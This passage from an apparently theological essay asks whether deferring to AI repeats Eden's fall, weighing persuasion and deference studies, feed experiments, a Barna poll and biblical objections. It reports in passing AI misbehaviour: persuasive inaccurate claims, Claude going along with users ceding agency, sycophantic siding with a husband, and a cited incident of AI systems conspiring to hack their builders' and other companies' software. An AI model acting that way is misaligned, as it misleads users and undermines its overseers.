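A chatbot that argues against its user is a better test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered them cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

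The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Speakers who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with one of 18 professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Most of these effects faded. Among participants recontacted five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI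 had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found AI persuasive. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, the seven models they tested were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

These persuasion experiments all measure influence, though some deference is probably mixed in. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. Whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. A listener may follow an argument carefully and still take most of its facts on trust. There is little sign, however, that this trust is specific to machines. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*,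 describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points, whether the label credited AI or a human expert.

### Users who hand over decisions

Experiments use situations designed by researchers, so they can't show how often people defer to AI in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used one AI model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another to rate the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. When they compared the second model's ratings with human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level.

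The scale closest to deference is authority projection. At the severe level, users treat the AI as a sovereign or divine authority, with statements such as "I submit to your wisdom completely". Some called it "Master", asked permission for routine decisions and described themselves as its servants. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 3,900 reached the severe level. Users handed over moral judgment to a severe degree, for example by trusting only Claude's ethical guidance, in about one conversation in 2,100, and severely delegated personal decisions and actions in about one in 6,000.

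The rate of one in 3,900 probably overstates sincere submission. Some of the "Master" conversations were roleplay, and in others the classifier had the relationship backwards, because the user was the master and wanted Claude to serve. Severe cases were also more common than moderate ones, the reverse of the pattern on every other scale. This would make sense if many of the severe cases were a separate activity, such as roleplay, rather than extreme cases of ordinary trust. Still, at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 such cases daily.

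Mild cases are much more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations on the three main scales, which cover users' beliefs, values and actions. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level on one of these scales, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users asked what to say to a partner, sent Claude's wording unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later expressed regret, saying, for example, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

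Anthropic's summary says that these people were "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and that Claude went along with it but mostly did not push them. This fits Genesis 3 better than coercion would, since the serpent forces nobody, although it does start the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues measured signs of deference without a comparison group, so they do not know how often the same people say "just tell me what to do" to a sister or a doctor. They saw each conversation in isolation and could not distinguish a user who thought the advice over and ignored it from one who obeyed it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, these signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether people were deferring more or whether different people were leaving ratings.

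### Being steered by a feed

Recommendation systems affect people without giving them advice. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension moved posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms higher in some people's feeds and lower in others', while a control group kept the usual order. Over ten days, people who saw fewer such posts warmed to the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by about as much.

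In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved people towards more conservative positions on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

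Both experiments measure influence rather than deference. A user may weigh every post carefully and still form views he would not have formed from a different selection. The serpent influenced Eve by speaking to her, whereas a feed influences users through the posts it shows them.

Whether a person received an answer he could reject matters more than whether he asked for one. In the fourth experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the chatbot's answers appeared on the screen unrequested, and people rarely declined to answer. They could still have rejected what the chatbot told them. Users of a feed can't do the same, because they usually don't know what the ranking favours. A person may be at fault for spending hours on an app, but it is hard to blame him for obeying an instruction he never received.

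### The poll on pastors and chatbots

The claim that one in three Christians find a chatbot's spiritual advice as reliable as a pastor's comes from the Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, and its partner Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. According to Christianity Daily, Barna asked 1,514 US adults in November 2025 whether they agreed that spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor". Thirty per cent of all adults and 34 per cent of practising Christians agreed "somewhat" or "strongly".

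The claim is therefore accurate for practising Christians in the United States if "somewhat" counts, but people have repeated it loosely. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans' Lives*, from February 2026, puts the share of adults at "nearly one in three". Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, from May, and Barna's website put it at "one in three". The figure for millennials is 40 per cent in Christianity Daily and 44 per cent on Barna's website. The original figures of 34 and 30 per cent still appear in 99.5 The Word's *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds*.

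The question measures opinions about trustworthiness, not deference. Someone could agree because he thinks highly of chatbots or poorly of pastors. He could also agree and never ask a chatbot about God, or ask one every day and check each answer against the Bible. Roughly four in ten practising Christians told Barna that AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, which sounds more like reliance. In the May release, 48 per cent said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, yet 83 per cent worried about it misinterpreting scripture. Many people must hold both views, and their worry gives them a reason to check what AI tells them.

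### Frequency and fault

The wrong-answer experiments and the research on Claude conversations counted different things. People in the laboratory often accepted false answers, while severe submission appeared in one real conversation in several thousand. Someone who asks Claude for the colour of a cartoon turtle and believes the reply would count as deferring in the experiments, but would probably not register in the research on conversations. Ordinary deference on small matters may therefore be common even though severe submission, such as calling a chatbot "Master", is rare.

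The studies are more consistent in showing that people are poor judges of their own deference. Wrong advice made participants more confident, they trusted an AI more when it flattered them, and users rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude more favourably than average. Polls that ask people how much they trust AI may therefore miss much of the problem.

The evidence is weakest on whether people adopt an answer because it is the machine's, as the definition of deference requires. To test this, an experimenter would have to present the same wrong answer as coming from a chatbot, a stranger and an expert, and see whether people adopted it more often when it was attributed to the chatbot. The experiments that varied the supposed source found no difference, but they dealt with quarrels and policies, where no answer can be verified as correct. People may defer to AI much as they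 defer to any fluent adviser. That would still support the sixth premise, but it would suggest that the machine's rank plays no part in why people follow it.

Results of this kind cannot show that deference is a sin, because a sin requires a duty that the person broke, and that duty has to come from theology or ethics. Shaw and Nave could call an answer wrong because the puzzle had a solution, but a wrong answer is not a moral fault, and people taking the film quiz had no duty to form their own views on its questions. Following the chatbot when it was right raised people's scores, but if deference were sinful in itself, they would have sinned even then. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Sharma and colleagues say much the same about deference, giving the example of children who follow their parents' guidance.

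The other half of the sixth premise, that people defer to AI where they ought to obey God, remains untested. None of these researchers set a machine's advice against what the participant believed God had commanded, which is the situation in Genesis 3. An experiment could count how many believers followed the machine's advice, but whether they had sinned would still depend on whether the command really was God's.

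## Objections to the analogy and the replies

Deferring to AI can be wrong without repeating what Adam and Eve did. Whether it repeats what they did depends on how closely AI resembles the serpent. Three objections draw mostly on published writing about AI: that AI is an artefact, that a company stands behind it, and that it sometimes judges better than people do. None of those writers was attacking the reversal reading, so applying their points to it is a further step. Two more objections come from the biblical text and seem to have no published advocate among writers on AI. The first is that most AI advice contradicts no command of God, and the second is that the Bible praises people for learning from animals.

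Much of the published material comes from one exchange of essays. Jonathan Barlow, who has a doctorate in historical theology, opened it with the Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*. The computer scientist Derek Schuurman, the shareholder advocate Isaac Willour and the political writer Brad Littlejohn replied.

### An artefact without a will

The serpent was a living creature with some purpose of its own, whereas AI is made by people and, on most Christian accounts, wants nothing. The Bible often describes people submitting to things they have made, but in passages about idols, not in Genesis 3. In Psalm 115 the idols are silver and gold, with mouths that cannot speak and eyes that cannot see. In Isaiah 44 a man cuts down a tree, burns half of it to warm himself and bake bread, carves the rest into a god and begs it to save him, never asking whether it is a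 lie. A preacher worried about AI could use these texts instead of Genesis 3.

The idol texts also describe an effect missing from Genesis 3. The psalmist says that people who make idols become like them (115:8), and Littlejohn builds his Theopolis Institute essay on that line. He says ancient sculptors exaggerated the features that worshippers admired, and the worshippers then measured themselves against the statue. He borrows from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who applied the psalm to technology. On this account, people build a device to extend an ability they value, then mistake the device for a picture of themselves and try to match it. Littlejohn thinks AI offers a picture of mind without body and work without rest. He thinks people are already copying it, and points to burnout in Silicon Valley and to students who accept that only their output counts.

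Littlejohn offers impressions and no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. Nothing in Eden corresponds to it, since the serpent promised the couple that they would be like God, and no one in the chapter wants to be like the serpent.

Schuurman's essay for the Theopolis Institute suggests a sharper form of the objection. He dislikes even Barlow's description of AI as an image of man, because it blurs the line between people and machines. He prefers McLuhan's idea that a machine extends one limited human capacity, as writing extends memory and a car extends the foot. He tells his students not to build machines that pretend to be human, and calls the risk "ontological confusion", or confusion about what kind of thing one is dealing with. By his standard, casting AI as the serpent may spread this confusion, since it gives a machine a character's part in a story. Willour, also writing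 for Theopolis, similarly worries that people who treat a chatbot's output as invariably good or invariably malevolent come close to crediting it with an agency that belongs only to creatures and to God.

The best reply comes from Paul, who may have had Eden in mind when he wrote about idols. In Romans 1, people exchange the glory of God for images of human beings, birds, animals and reptiles, and serve the creature instead of the Creator. The New Testament scholar Morna Hooker argued in 1960 that Paul modelled this passage on Adam's fall. Her verbal evidence, as summarised in Peter Leithart's *Adam in Romans 1* (Theopolis Institute, 2003), is that Paul puts "likeness" and "image" close together, as in Genesis 1:26, and lists the animals in the order of Genesis 1. Douglas Milne's *Genesis 3 in the Letter to the Romans* (1980) adds that Paul's idolaters, like Adam, know that their conduct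 deserves death.

In the Theopolis Institute's *Adam in Romans 1* (2009), Leithart still accepts that Adam is a model for the idolaters, but thinks Hooker is wrong to look for Paul's whole sequence, from idolatry to sexual sin to general wickedness, in Genesis 3. He also points out that Paul is echoing Psalm 106, which is about Israel's fall at Sinai, where the people worshipped a golden calf. The calf was an artefact in the shape of an animal, so it would suit a preacher who wanted to combine the two kinds of text.

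However, Paul's link supports the reversal reading less than it first appears to. Milne thinks Adam's idolatry lay in rejecting God's lordship for a life centred on himself. If so, the creature Adam put in God's place was himself, and Paul's link does not support treating the snake as an idol.

The objection that AI has no will is less serious. People can submit to something without a will, such as a horoscope. DeBenedictis, writing as pastormiles, judges AI by what it does to people rather than by what it is. The couple's guilt likewise depended on what they did, regardless of what was going on inside the serpent.

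In one respect Eden fits AI better than the idol texts do, because the serpent answers the woman. It contradicts what she has just said and gives a reason. Isaiah's carpenter gets no answer from his block of wood, so any guidance he finds there is his own. Barlow, like the Vatican, thinks that the ability to answer makes AI a more dangerous idol.

So the objection succeeds for worries about worship, dependence or imitation, which the idol texts address more closely and explicitly, but not for the worry about bad advice. It also suggests a better basis for the fifth premise, that AI is a made thing under human rule. Barlow distinguishes maker from artefact in a way that parallels the distinction between Creator and creature. AI would then rank below people because people made it, whatever the commission to rule covers, though hardly anyone who uses a chatbot helped make it.

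### The priest behind the statue

Barlow describes a two-foot statue of the falcon god Horus in a Chicago museum, with a gold crown and a shaft running from the base of its tail to its golden beak. Archaeologists recovered it in 1919 from an Egyptian temple, where it stood above a hidden room. A priest in that room could pull cords to make the beak and crown seem to nod, and could answer worshippers' questions through the shaft. The museum also has a small piece of pottery on which someone asked whether to hire a servant and whether she would be any good. If a householder asked Horus such a question and followed the answer, he obeyed a priest, even if he believed he was obeying the god.

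The same may be true of someone who follows a chatbot. Barlow notes that private companies choose the writing the system learns from, train it to be helpful and encouraging, and package it for the public. Christopher Watkin, a fellow of the Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics, is harsher in The Gospel Coalition's *How AI Makes Us Sovereign Slaves*, describing people who seek communion with a persona that a corporation has engineered to maximise engagement and profit. If these writers are right, the user is submitting to other people, so the reversal reading does not apply.

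One reply is that Eden may have had a hidden speaker too. Sefaria's *Parashat Balak* quotes Samuel Shuckford, an eighteenth-century writer who thought an invisible agent moved the serpent's tongue, as one later moved the tongue of Balaam's donkey. In a Times of Israel blog post, Weisberg reports that the medieval rabbi Saadiah Gaon believed an angel spoke for both animals, though Ibn Ezra, who passed on this opinion, decided that the animals spoke for themselves. A reader who accepts a hidden speaker can still blame Adam and Eve for following what looked to them like a snake.

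This reply is weaker for AI than for Eden, because the people behind an AI are barely hidden. Most people who use ChatGPT know that a company runs it. Someone who trusts its answers because he trusts OpenAI knows that he is trusting people.

A better reply comes from Barlow's own comparison, in which he says that no priest speaks directly through a chatbot. The priest of Horus heard the question and chose the answer, but normally nobody at an AI company has read the user's question or approved the reply, which may be one the company tried to prevent. The company is more like an animal trainer than a ventriloquist, because a trainer does not choose everything the animal does.

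Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how closely the output serves somebody's purpose. If an app recommends a hotel because the hotel paid for the recommendation, a user who follows it is following the wishes of a business. But if a chatbot invents a Bible verse, no human being told the user that verse. Only the second case leaves room for the reversal reading, so the comparison with the serpent, oddly, fits AI best when its makers have the least control over it.

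### Advice that contradicts no command

The serpent's advice was bad because God had forbidden the fruit. If it had recommended figs instead, the couple could have followed its advice without doing anything wrong. God had given them every other tree, and Milne notes that Adam's obedience depended entirely on a single command. Most questions people ask AI concern things God has not forbidden. Someone who asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, and does what it recommends without a second thought, has not set its word above God's. The third premise, that the couple took the serpent's word over God's, therefore has no counterpart in most uses of AI.

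A defender can point out that chatbots sometimes approve of things that Christians believe God forbids, such as the deceit and forgery in the research by Cheng and colleagues. But the researchers chose those examples because they were harmful, so the results show that the match with Eden can occur, not that it is common.

An essay in The Gospel Coalition, very probably by Watkin, supports a broader reply. It comes from a book to which he contributed two chapters, according to the editor's introduction to an interview with him in The Gospel Coalition, and it shares its structure and several phrases with his lecture in *Christopher Watkin and AI* (2025). In the essay, he argues that God's commission to Adam and Eve makes sense only within their communion with him, so filling and subduing the earth expresses a relationship. On this view, no human task is simply neutral, and handing one to a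 machine always has something to do with God. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because eating figs was also part of the couple's life with God, and a recommendation from the serpent would not have made it a sin.

A third reply appeals to a duty to judge. Paul tells the Thessalonians to test everything (1 Thessalonians 5:21), and others depend on the judgment of parents, judges and pastors. A pastor who preaches a chatbot's answer unchecked has failed in that duty even if the sermon is sound. The reply is right, and it explains why deference can be wrong even when the advice contradicts no command. But it supports the half of the sixth premise that has less to do with Eden. God charged the couple with eating what he had forbidden, not with failing to think for themselves, and the woman did think for herself before she ate.

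On Milne's reading, Paul also applies the story outside Eden, describing his own experience in Romans 7 as a repetition of Adam's. The commandment not to covet replaces the command about the tree, and sin deceives Paul from within through the commandment itself. There is no serpent in Paul's version, but there is still a command. The usual warning about AI keeps the creature and leaves out the command, although the story needs the command more.

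This objection weakens the analogy more than the first two do. The analogy then fits only a narrow class of cases, in which a person already knows what he ought to do and a machine gives him reasons not to do it. The serpent misquoted the command and then explained why the penalty would not apply, and a chatbot can do much the same with a promise or a law. In other cases, deferring to a machine may be foolish, lazy or unfair to other people, but Genesis 3 does not show why.

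### The donkey, the ant and the beasts

The Bible repeatedly sends people to animals for instruction. Proverbs 6:6 tells the lazy man to go to the ant, consider its ways and be wise. In Job 12:7, Job tells his friends to ask the beasts, who will teach them. In Numbers 22, the king of Moab summons the seer Balaam to curse Israel. God lets Balaam go on condition that he does only what God tells him, but then becomes angry and sends an angel with a sword to block the road. Balaam's donkey sees the angel three times. She turns aside at first and finally lies down under Balaam, who beats her each time. God then opens her mouth, and she asks Balaam what she has done to deserve the beatings.

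Balaam's donkey and the serpent are the only two animals in the Hebrew Bible that talk to people, and scholars have compared them for reasons unrelated to AI. George Savran (1994), in *Beastly Speech*, found that they play complementary roles. Both stories are about blessing and curse, seeing and understanding, and obeying or disobeying God. According to Howard (2008), in *Animal Speech as Revelation in Genesis 3 and Numbers 22*, Savran also noticed that each animal has knowledge of God that the human lacks and passes it on by speaking.

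Howard goes much further, concluding that the serpent and Balaam's donkey are both closer to God than the human characters are, and that people who listen to them can hear the voice of God. The serpent refers to a command it cannot have heard, since God gave the command before making the animals, and it correctly predicts what the fruit will do. The woman sees that the tree is good after talking with the serpent. After Balaam talks with the donkey, God uncovers his eyes and he sees the angel. If Howard is right, preachers who use Eden to warn against listening to lower creatures have reversed the story's meaning.

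Howard's case is much stronger for the donkey than for the serpent. The narrator says that God opened the donkey's mouth but says nothing similar about the serpent, whose advice leads to a curse. An adviser may know a good deal about God without speaking for him. Howard admits that the two stories end very differently and that the serpent either intended the harm or failed to foresee it.

The biblical examples also involve much less obedience than the objection requires. The lazy man watches the ant and draws his own conclusion, so he relies on the ant without obeying it. Job's beasts know that God made them and holds their lives in his hand (12:9-10), but they give no advice about what to do. Balaam's donkey asks him whether she has ever treated him this way before, and he answers no. She is appealing to her record, which he can check against years of riding her. He then sees the angel for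 himself, and he is answering the angel when he offers to turn back (22:34). The woman had no such record for the serpent, and she could test its claim about the fruit only by eating it.

So the reversal reading holds in its best-supported form, in which a ruler may listen to a subject but must not let it decide. Any stricter form fails, including one that treats merely consulting a machine as a kind of abdication.

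The two stories are also close to a controlled comparison, and it counts against the fourth premise. The serpent and Balaam's donkey are both animals that rank below the person they address, yet God curses the serpent and the angel vindicates the donkey. Their rank therefore cannot be what made heeding the serpent wrong, though it may still have made the wrong more shameful, as Calvin held.

Numbers 22 has a further lesson for people in charge of capable machines. The Jewish Theological Seminary's *Listening to Lions* points out that Balaam's donkey communicates with him well before God opens her mouth. She swerved each time because something was wrong on the road, and Balaam treated her warnings as insubordination. A driver who switches off a collision alarm because it annoys him makes the same mistake, and he isn't defending human dominion by doing so.

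### Where the machine judges better

The most practical objection to the analogy is that a ruler governs badly if he ignores a minister who is usually right. Barlow gives this objection a theological basis, holding that God's plan runs from a garden to a populous city and will take more than unaided human intelligence. God gave the craftsman Bezalel the skill he needed to build the tabernacle from treasure the Israelites had carried out of Egypt. In the Bible, the descendants of the murderer Cain were the first to work metal and make musical instruments, but God's people later put such inventions to good use. Barlow asks whether androids might be a similar gift.

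RealClearBooks' *AI and the Cultural Mandate* (2026) reverses the charge of abdication. It argues that people gave up their dominion in the last century by submitting to technocratic organisation, and that AI offers tools for taking control back. It also predicts that these tools will revitalise American companies, so it is hardly neutral, but the argument does not depend on motive. Willour gives the more concrete example of stopping adults from grooming children in online games. This requires going through more data than a person has time for or a company can afford to pay people to read, and the work is psychologically damaging. AI can sort the data, while people supply the moral judgment that grooming is evil and enforce the law against it. A platform that refused this help to keep humans in charge would be leaving children at risk out of pride.

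Barlow also thinks Christians have no reason to feel humiliated by a machine that outperforms them. In May 2026 an intern at the robotics company Figure AI competed against one of its humanoid robots at sorting packages for ten hours. He sorted 12,924 and won by 192. Barlow objects to people treating such contests as tests of human worth, not to the prospect that they will soon lose them. He calls this error "commensurability", meaning that humans and machines are placed on a single scale. Angels can reason and speak too, he says, yet God became a human being and not an angel.

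This supports the distinction between office and ability, but it also raises a problem for the reversal reading. The created order looks like a scale, with God at the top and animals at the bottom. If AI is not on the scale, it can't be lower on it. Barlow would answer that making and serving are relations, not positions on a scale. That is enough for the reversal reading, since a servant can be cleverer than the master he serves.

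The first of the three remaining replies concerns accountability. In the Gospel Coalition essay, Watkin argues that God held Adam and Eve responsible, but nobody can hold a chatbot responsible. If it encourages someone to commit suicide, its makers can retrain it but cannot punish it, because it has no liberty or money to lose and no single life to live. Watkin says that many of his students would prefer a human examiner to an AI one that was measurably more consistent and perceptive, because the human can be held accountable for the mark. This is his impression as a teacher, not a survey result.

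God punishes the serpent in Genesis 3, which complicates Watkin's comparison. The serpent shared the consequences of its advice, while a chatbot bears none, so a person who follows a chatbot is even less able to shift the blame than the woman was. But knowing who is accountable for a decision doesn't tell that person what to decide. A human examiner may mark a student's work less well than a machine would, and a doctor who overrules a better machine to prove that he is in charge must answer for that too.

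The second reply is that people who are always right to agree may still lose the ability to judge for themselves. Schuurman reports McLuhan's warning that a tool weakens the ability it extends, so people who drive everywhere become less fit to walk. Barlow himself fears that people will hand over judgment and conscience until each becomes "an atrophied node of our own artifact". In his interview with The Gospel Coalition, Watkin compares a life without effort to joining a gym and asking the trainer to take all the weights off. Willour is less worried, because people accepted cars and aeroplanes even though their legs became somewhat weaker, and nobody thinks this threatens humanity.

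They may all be right about different abilities. Most people can safely forget how to read a paper map, but not how to tell when the machine has gone wrong, because relying on the machine depends on that ability. People can easily lose it by following good advice for years without checking.

In the third reply, Littlejohn doubts that people have AI under control. Barlow writes that AI systems are accomplishing the tasks people assign them, and Littlejohn answers, "Well, yes, sometimes." He cites a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which he describes as AI systems conspiring to find flaws in their own builders' software and to hack other companies. He also distrusts Barlow's talk of building God's city. In Revelation the New Jerusalem comes down from heaven, and the last time Christians expected machines to help bring in an age of peace, the First World War followed. He accepts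 that AI may be plunder from Egypt, but thinks it must be melted down and recast before it is fit for the tabernacle. Exodus supports his caution, since the Israelites left Egypt with a great deal of gold and made the calf before they made the tabernacle.

The fifth objection still succeeds against any general warning to keep AI's judgment below one's own. Heeding a system is part of ruling well when someone has tested it on the task in hand and found it better than people, a person answers for the result, and that person could notice a failure. But "better" has to be measurable. A hospital can compare a system's readings with what surgeons later find, whereas nobody has a comparable record of whether couples should have stayed married.

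### Four cases

The first four premises are about Eden and stay the same whatever the technology. The last three vary from case to case.

| Case | Is the AI under human rule? | Does the user defer where he ought to judge or obey God? | Does he repeat the fault in Eden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation app | Yes | He defers, but seldom has a duty to choose the route himself | No |
| Diagnostic aid | Yes, while the doctor can overrule it | Sometimes | No, though he may be negligent |
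| Video feed | Its owner controls it far more than the viewer does | Seldom, because it gives no advice | No |
| Chatbot asked whether to end a marriage | Yes | He may | He may |

A driver who turns left because his navigation app directs him to is deferring to it. But God has not told him which road to take, and the app has better information about the traffic than he does. If deference to a creature or artefact were wrong in itself, this would be among the most common sins in the world, which is a good reason to think it isn't wrong. The case changes if he follows the app past a sign saying that the bridge is closed. Someone with authority over the road has warned him, and the app's directions imply that he can ignore the warning. The sign makes this a small but fairly exact parallel to the scene at the tree.

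**Diagnostic aid.** DeBenedictis counts a system that speeds up diagnosis as a legitimate extension of the doctor's capacity. A system that reads scans better than the doctor is a harder case. She owes her patient the best available care and a person who will answer for it, but neither duty requires her to reach every conclusion unaided. Doctors already accept laboratory results that they could not produce themselves. She goes wrong if she signs the report without looking, or if she withholds something she knows about the patient that the system does not. She can also go wrong by rejecting correct advice from the system, as people in experiments with AI have often done. The comparison with the serpent would not help her tell these errors apart.

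**Video feed.** Barlow mentions TikTok in his account of AI as a machine that ensnares people, which he distinguishes from AI as an oracle that answers their questions. He compares the ensnaring machine to the nets in Proverbs, and a bird caught in a net has not followed anyone's advice. The objection about the company behind the system is strongest here because the feed's owner decides what the ranking rewards, and the person most responsible may be an executive the viewer has never heard of. Psalm 115, which warns that people become like what they trust, describes the viewer's danger better than Genesis 3 does.

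The case closest to the Eden story is a Christian husband who asks a chatbot whether to end his marriage. He has made a vow, and he knows the words of Jesus that people should not separate what God has joined (Mark 10:9). The chatbot has only his account of his wife and, if it behaves like those in the research on sycophancy, will probably side with him. Mere Orthodoxy complains that Anthropic now trains its chatbot to act as a "brilliant friend", and a friend's opinion is harder to discount than a search result. If the chatbot tells him that a promise made at 24 does not bind the man he has become, and he leaves because it said so, he has let an artefact overrule what he believed God required, on a matter that was his to decide. The last three premises then all apply, though the seventh applies only as far as the disputed fourth allows.

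Small changes to the chatbot example make it a poor analogy for Genesis 3. If a man uses the conversation to work out what to ask a counsellor, he has relied on the chatbot without deferring to it. If the user is a wife whose husband beats her, the chatbot is right to urge her to get to safety, and a pastor who sends her home is wrong despite his higher rank. Many Christians also believe that the Bible permits divorce after adultery or desertion, so advice to leave may not contradict any command.

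Even the unaltered case leaves the old doubt about whether the adviser's rank matters. Suppose the husband had heard the same argument from his brother, and had left his wife because his brother said so. He would still have broken his vow and abandoned her. A follower of Calvin could say that it is more humiliating to do this because a machine said so, but the humiliation is a small part of what the husband did wrong.
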